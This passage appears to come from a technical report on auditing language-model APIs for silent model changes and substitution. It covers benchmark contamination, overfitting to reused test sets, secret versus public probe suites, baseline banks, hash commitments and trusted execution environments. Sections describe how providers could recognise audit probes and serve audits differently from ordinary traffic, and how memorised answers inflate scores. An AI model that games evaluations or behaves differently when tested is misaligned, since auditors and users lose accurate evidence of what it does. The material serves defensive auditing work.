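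Current commercial models show similar signs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of whether models could guess missing parts of a question that the rest of the question did not imply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks.

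Studies differ on whether leakage changes how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds mostly similar inflation across 47 models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that some base models, which have not been fine-tuned, can reproduce whole test questions and their answers. Rankings changed when the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions. This correction is harsh because a model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

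Even uniform inflation is a problem when comparing two versions of a model. The newer version may have trained on more recent web pages, so its score can rise without any gain in ability.

### Why a memorised answer stops reacting

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and the next version has memorised the answer and gives it 99% of the time. The tester will notice the jump but may mistake it for an improvement. The question is then a poor probe for later changes, because the information in each answer, $p(1-p)$, has fallen by a factor of about 25, from 0.25 to 0.0099. An update that lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5 relative to the wrong one would have reduced the pass rate from 50% to 38% before memorisation, but now reduces it only from 99% to 98.4%.

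Memorised answers can also hide a loss of ability. A model may recall the answer to a published arithmetic problem while getting similar new problems wrong. If several models memorise the answers to the same questions, those questions no longer help to tell the models apart.

Contamination is mainly a problem for questions with right answers. Border inputs and requests for a random choice have no right answers to memorise, so publishing them probably does less harm in this respect.

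### Tuning towards a known test

Developers can overfit to a test without training on its questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as one way information about a test reaches a model. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all such questions right, and tests them on the same 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 83% on average. The developer then releases that version, although it is no better than the others.

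A more serious problem for outside testers is that developers hold back versions that fail their own tests, so a public suite that a developer runs before every release will rarely show a drop afterwards. Anthropic's first tests, for example, did not detect the harm from its instruction to keep answers short, and an outsider who repeated them would probably have found nothing either.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how to limit this kind of overfitting when a researcher keeps consulting the same held-out data and bases each new question on earlier results. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, computes each result on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The number of questions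 the held-out set can safely be used for grows exponentially with its size, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, dealt with public leaderboards. Suppose a contestant submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 60% without any knowledge of the subject. The Ladder prevents most of this by showing a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. With $n$ questions and $k$ submissions, the error in the best displayed score is at most of the order of

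$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

Both methods limit what contestants can learn from scores. They fit API monitoring poorly because the provider usually receives no scores but does see the probes, and adding noise to the results doesn't hide them. The theory also assumes that the questions are a random sample from a population and that the tester wants the population's average, whereas someone monitoring an API picks probes for their unusual sensitivity.

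The theory is more useful to a tester who runs a public dashboard. Developers have less to tune towards if the tester publishes only confirmed changes and not the result for each probe.

### When a provider recognises a probe

Publishing a suite makes its probes easier to recognise. If a dishonest provider treats recognised probes specially, a passed audit is weak evidence of the service that other users receive. Fang and colleagues assume that a reseller may know their method, KBF, and any published probes, and they say that KBF is not secure against perfect recognition. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* points out that a provider that recognises probes may send a different share of requests to a substitute model during audits than in ordinary traffic.

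This risk depends on the provider's intentions. A provider that misroutes requests by accident, as Anthropic did in 2025, isn't trying to avoid detection, so a public suite is just as good as a secret one at finding the fault.

### What a fixed suite is good for

A suite that stays the same for a year gives one continuous series of answers, so the tester can see whether a change lasted and whether several small changes added up to a large one. The tester also needs to record only one baseline for each version of the model.

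Sending the same prompts to every provider also makes their results comparable. Leshin and colleagues, whose monitoring system uses a fixed set, calculate how far each provider's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others serving the same model. They divide this distance by the median across providers, so a value of 2 means twice the median distance. If each provider received different prompts, the prompts could account for part of the distance.

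Anyone can repeat a test that uses published prompts, which matters if the tester accuses a company of swapping models. Private tests lack this advantage. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that they lose the openness that lets others audit and reuse the results. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with private questions, publishes only example questions, which are not part of the live test.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes between publishing a test's questions, which can make it less valid, and publishing its procedure, which can make it more valid by holding the testers to account. A tester could therefore take a middle course by publishing how they choose probes, set thresholds and handle alarms, while keeping the current probes private.

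### How long secrecy lasts

A secret probe can't appear on a published list or in a developer's routine tests. But the provider sees it every time the tester sends it, so it becomes less secret with use, even if the tester never publishes anything.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) takes the strictest approach by using each private benchmark only once. Its software builds the questions from recent research papers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) similarly proposes keeping questions secret until the test begins and publishing them afterwards.

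To monitor an endpoint for drift, the tester must first collect a baseline by sending it every probe, so the provider has seen them all before the first check. When the tester audits a reseller against the developer's official API, the baseline comes from the developer, so only the developer sees the probes in advance. Secret probes are therefore much more useful for auditing resellers than for monitoring drift at a single provider.

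### A bank of baseline answers

Benchmark designers can replace their questions freely because they score each answer against a key. A change detector compares new answers with old ones, and a new probe has no old answers. Nobody can collect them once the old model is gone, so a tester who rotates probes needs either a trusted reference model that is still running or baseline answers to the new probes recorded in advance.

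A running reference is simpler because the tester can write new probes on the day of the check and send them to both the reference and the endpoint being tested. The reference could be the official API, a dated version that the developer still offers, or open weights on the tester's own hardware. If the developer announces that it will withdraw a dated version, the tester has until the withdrawal to record a bank of its responses.

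Suppose the tester prepares a bank of 500 probes and records 50 answers to each, which takes 25,000 short requests. At the prices in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, recording the bank costs $0.30 to $4.80, depending on the model. If the tester uses five unused probes a day and collects 50 new answers to each, the daily check takes 250 requests and the bank lasts 100 days.

The small baseline limits what each check can detect. With 50 answers to a single probe before an update and 50 after, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a shift from an even split to about 77–23. Combining the five probes raises that chance if the update affects several of them.

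Using new probes every day also prevents one unrepresentative baseline from affecting every check. Each day's probes have their own baseline, so baseline errors are independent from day to day, and the tester can more safely use e-values to combine evidence across days.

The main risk is that the model changes before the bank runs out. If the developer releases an official update on day 40, the 300 unused probes have baselines only for the old version. They could still show whether an endpoint has gone back to that version, but the tester has to record new answers to detect further changes. The two long-running monitoring studies suggested rates of about 0.6 and 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random times, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 15% at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one. A tester could waste fewer probes by recording smaller banks more often.

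A tester who uses border inputs first has to search for them, and has to repeat the search for each model. At the search rates measured on TinyChange's models, finding 500 for one model would take roughly 25,000 to 290,000 requests and cost up to about $5.

### Overlapping old and new probes

A tester without a large bank can replace a few probes at a time. For example, the tester might replace five probes in a 20-probe suite each week. The week before new probes enter the suite, the tester records the model's answers to them. If the existing 20 probes show no change that week, the recorded answers can serve as the baseline for the new probes.

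This approach can let slow drift into the baselines. If the gap between two tied tokens widens by 0.1 logits a month, a suite that compares results only with those from about the past month may not detect it. Over a year, the same drift would turn an even split into 77–23. Keeping a few probes permanently would reveal the total change.

| Schedule | Days on which the endpoint sees each probe | Source of the baseline | Main weakness |
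|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite, sent daily | All | Answers from the first day | The provider can learn the probes |
| Bank, five unused probes a day | 1 | Answers collected before the first check | An official update makes the rest of the bank outdated |
| 20 probes, five replaced each week | 28 | Answers from the week before a probe enters | Slow drift can enter the baselines |
| New probes with a running reference | 1 | The reference's answers on the same day | The tester needs a trusted reference |

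The second and fourth rows apply only if the tester collects the baseline from a different endpoint. If the tester monitors an endpoint against its own past, the days spent recording the baseline count too.

Running public and private probes side by side can also show whether a provider treats the public ones specially. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends comparing public questions with withheld ones to look for overfitting, after allowing for differences in difficulty. In an audit, the tester can use the reference's answers to make that correction. Suppose the reference's new answers differ from its stored ones on 2% of each set, while a reseller has 4 mismatches on 200 public probes and 20 on 200 private ones. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. It would suggest special treatment, but the tester should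 repeat the test with new private probes before accusing the reseller.

### New probes from a public recipe

Generating probes from a recipe, as KBF does, makes rotation cheaper. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues generated 531 probes for GPT-5.4 for $1.59 and 664 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 for $2.17. If each audit needed 200 unused probes, the GPT-5.4 set would last for two audits, but new probes for monthly audits would cost less than $10 a year. The supply of suitable facts may eventually run low. KBF stops searching a field when two rounds in a row yield nothing new, provided it has already found at least five.

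To check that KBF does not depend on one style of question, Fang and colleagues tested four other formats:

- fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers are names instead of numbers, such as the author of a novel set for a Kenyan school exam;
- direct questions with numerical answers;
- ten questions per request, which GPT-4.1 mini had reworded to sound more natural, without fixed instructions about the answer format;
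- the same reworded questions, sent one at a time.

In tests on five models, each format detected all ten substitutions and raised no false alarms in five trials without a substitution. With only 20 such trials across all formats, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Fang and colleagues recorded a new baseline for each format, so these results do not show that a tester can reword a probe and keep its old baseline. In the last two formats, GPT-4.1 mini extracted the numbers from the answers. If that model changed, the scores could change too, so the tester should save the original answers.

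Rewording test questions offers only limited protection against leaks. *BAITBENCH* cites research showing that paraphrased test questions can get past filters that look for exact matches in training data. Changing the substance of a question may work better. *Hubble* (2025) deliberately put test questions into models' training data, and the models did not apply what they had memorised to minimal pairs, near-copies that differ in a small detail. Even a small change in wording can break the tie in a border input, and the tester then has to search for a new input.

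A program can also generate an endless supply of questions with known answers. *EnigmaForge* (2026) generates puzzles from random seeds and proves that each has a unique solution, so the questions don't need to stay secret. No individual puzzle has a baseline, but if the generator stays the same, the average pass rate can serve as one. This comparison is noisier than repeating the same questions, because one day's puzzles may be harder than another's. For example, if a model always passes half of the possible puzzles and fails the rest, its score on a fixed set would never vary, but its score on 100 new puzzles a day would vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

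### Publishing a hash first

A tester can keep probes secret until a test is over and still prove that they chose them beforehand. Before the test, the tester puts the probes, baseline answers and alarm rule in a file and publishes its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents. After the test, the tester publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash.

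If the probes are short, someone could guess them and check each guess against the hash. Adding a long random string, known as a salt, to the file prevents this. Fang and colleagues used salted hashes to hide the names of the resellers they audited, but printed only eight of the usual 64 characters of each hash. An ordinary computer could find another name and salt that match those eight characters after about four billion attempts. Printing the full hash would give much stronger evidence that the names had not been changed.

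The hash shows that the file has not changed, but not that its baseline answers are genuine. A second tester can check them if the reference is still running. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes for many suites and later reveal only the one that gave the desired result. Requiring testers to release every hashed file by a set date would prevent this. *LLM Olympiad* proposes mandatory release after the test and also asks competitors to commit to a fixed model beforehand, but an outside tester can't impose that commitment on an API provider.

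After the tester publishes the secret probes, they can still be useful in a fixed public suite because they already have recorded baselines.

### The limits of text-only audits

Keeping probes secret does not help if they are insensitive to the change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods for detecting substitution from text and found that most had trouble with quantized models:

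- **Text classifiers.** The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' answers from those of 8-bit copies. With 10,000 training examples per version, accuracy was still only 49% to 52%, no better than guessing.
- **Identity questions.** Models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable details about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time.
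- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a graduate-level science test, the quantized copy did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%.
- **Exact matching.** With greedy decoding, the answers of commercial services to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of the same models on the researchers' own hardware.

The MMLU difference is detectable in principle. Repeated runs of the quantized model had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the unrounded difference was 0.33 points. A tester who knew the baseline exactly and accepted a 5% false alarm rate would need about 1.3 full runs of the exam to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 18,000 answers, far too many for frequent checks.

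Mixed routing was even harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance.

Later work has superseded some of these results. Cai and colleagues mostly used ordinary prompts and benchmarks rather than probes selected for sensitivity. Leshin and colleagues have since detected 8-bit quantization, and KBF has detected some simulated partial swaps. But these methods can still fail if a provider recognises the probes. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users was reliable against a determined provider. Log-probabilities were the strongest evidence they found, but many providers don't return them, and a tester also needs a copy of the model for comparison.

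Cai and colleagues therefore recommend trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a chip that can produce signed evidence of which code and weights they are running. Users who check this evidence don't need secret probes to verify the model, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to install the system and let them check the evidence. In a test with Llama 3 8B, using a trusted execution environment reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with one. Users would still need regression prompts, because a properly signed update could break their software.
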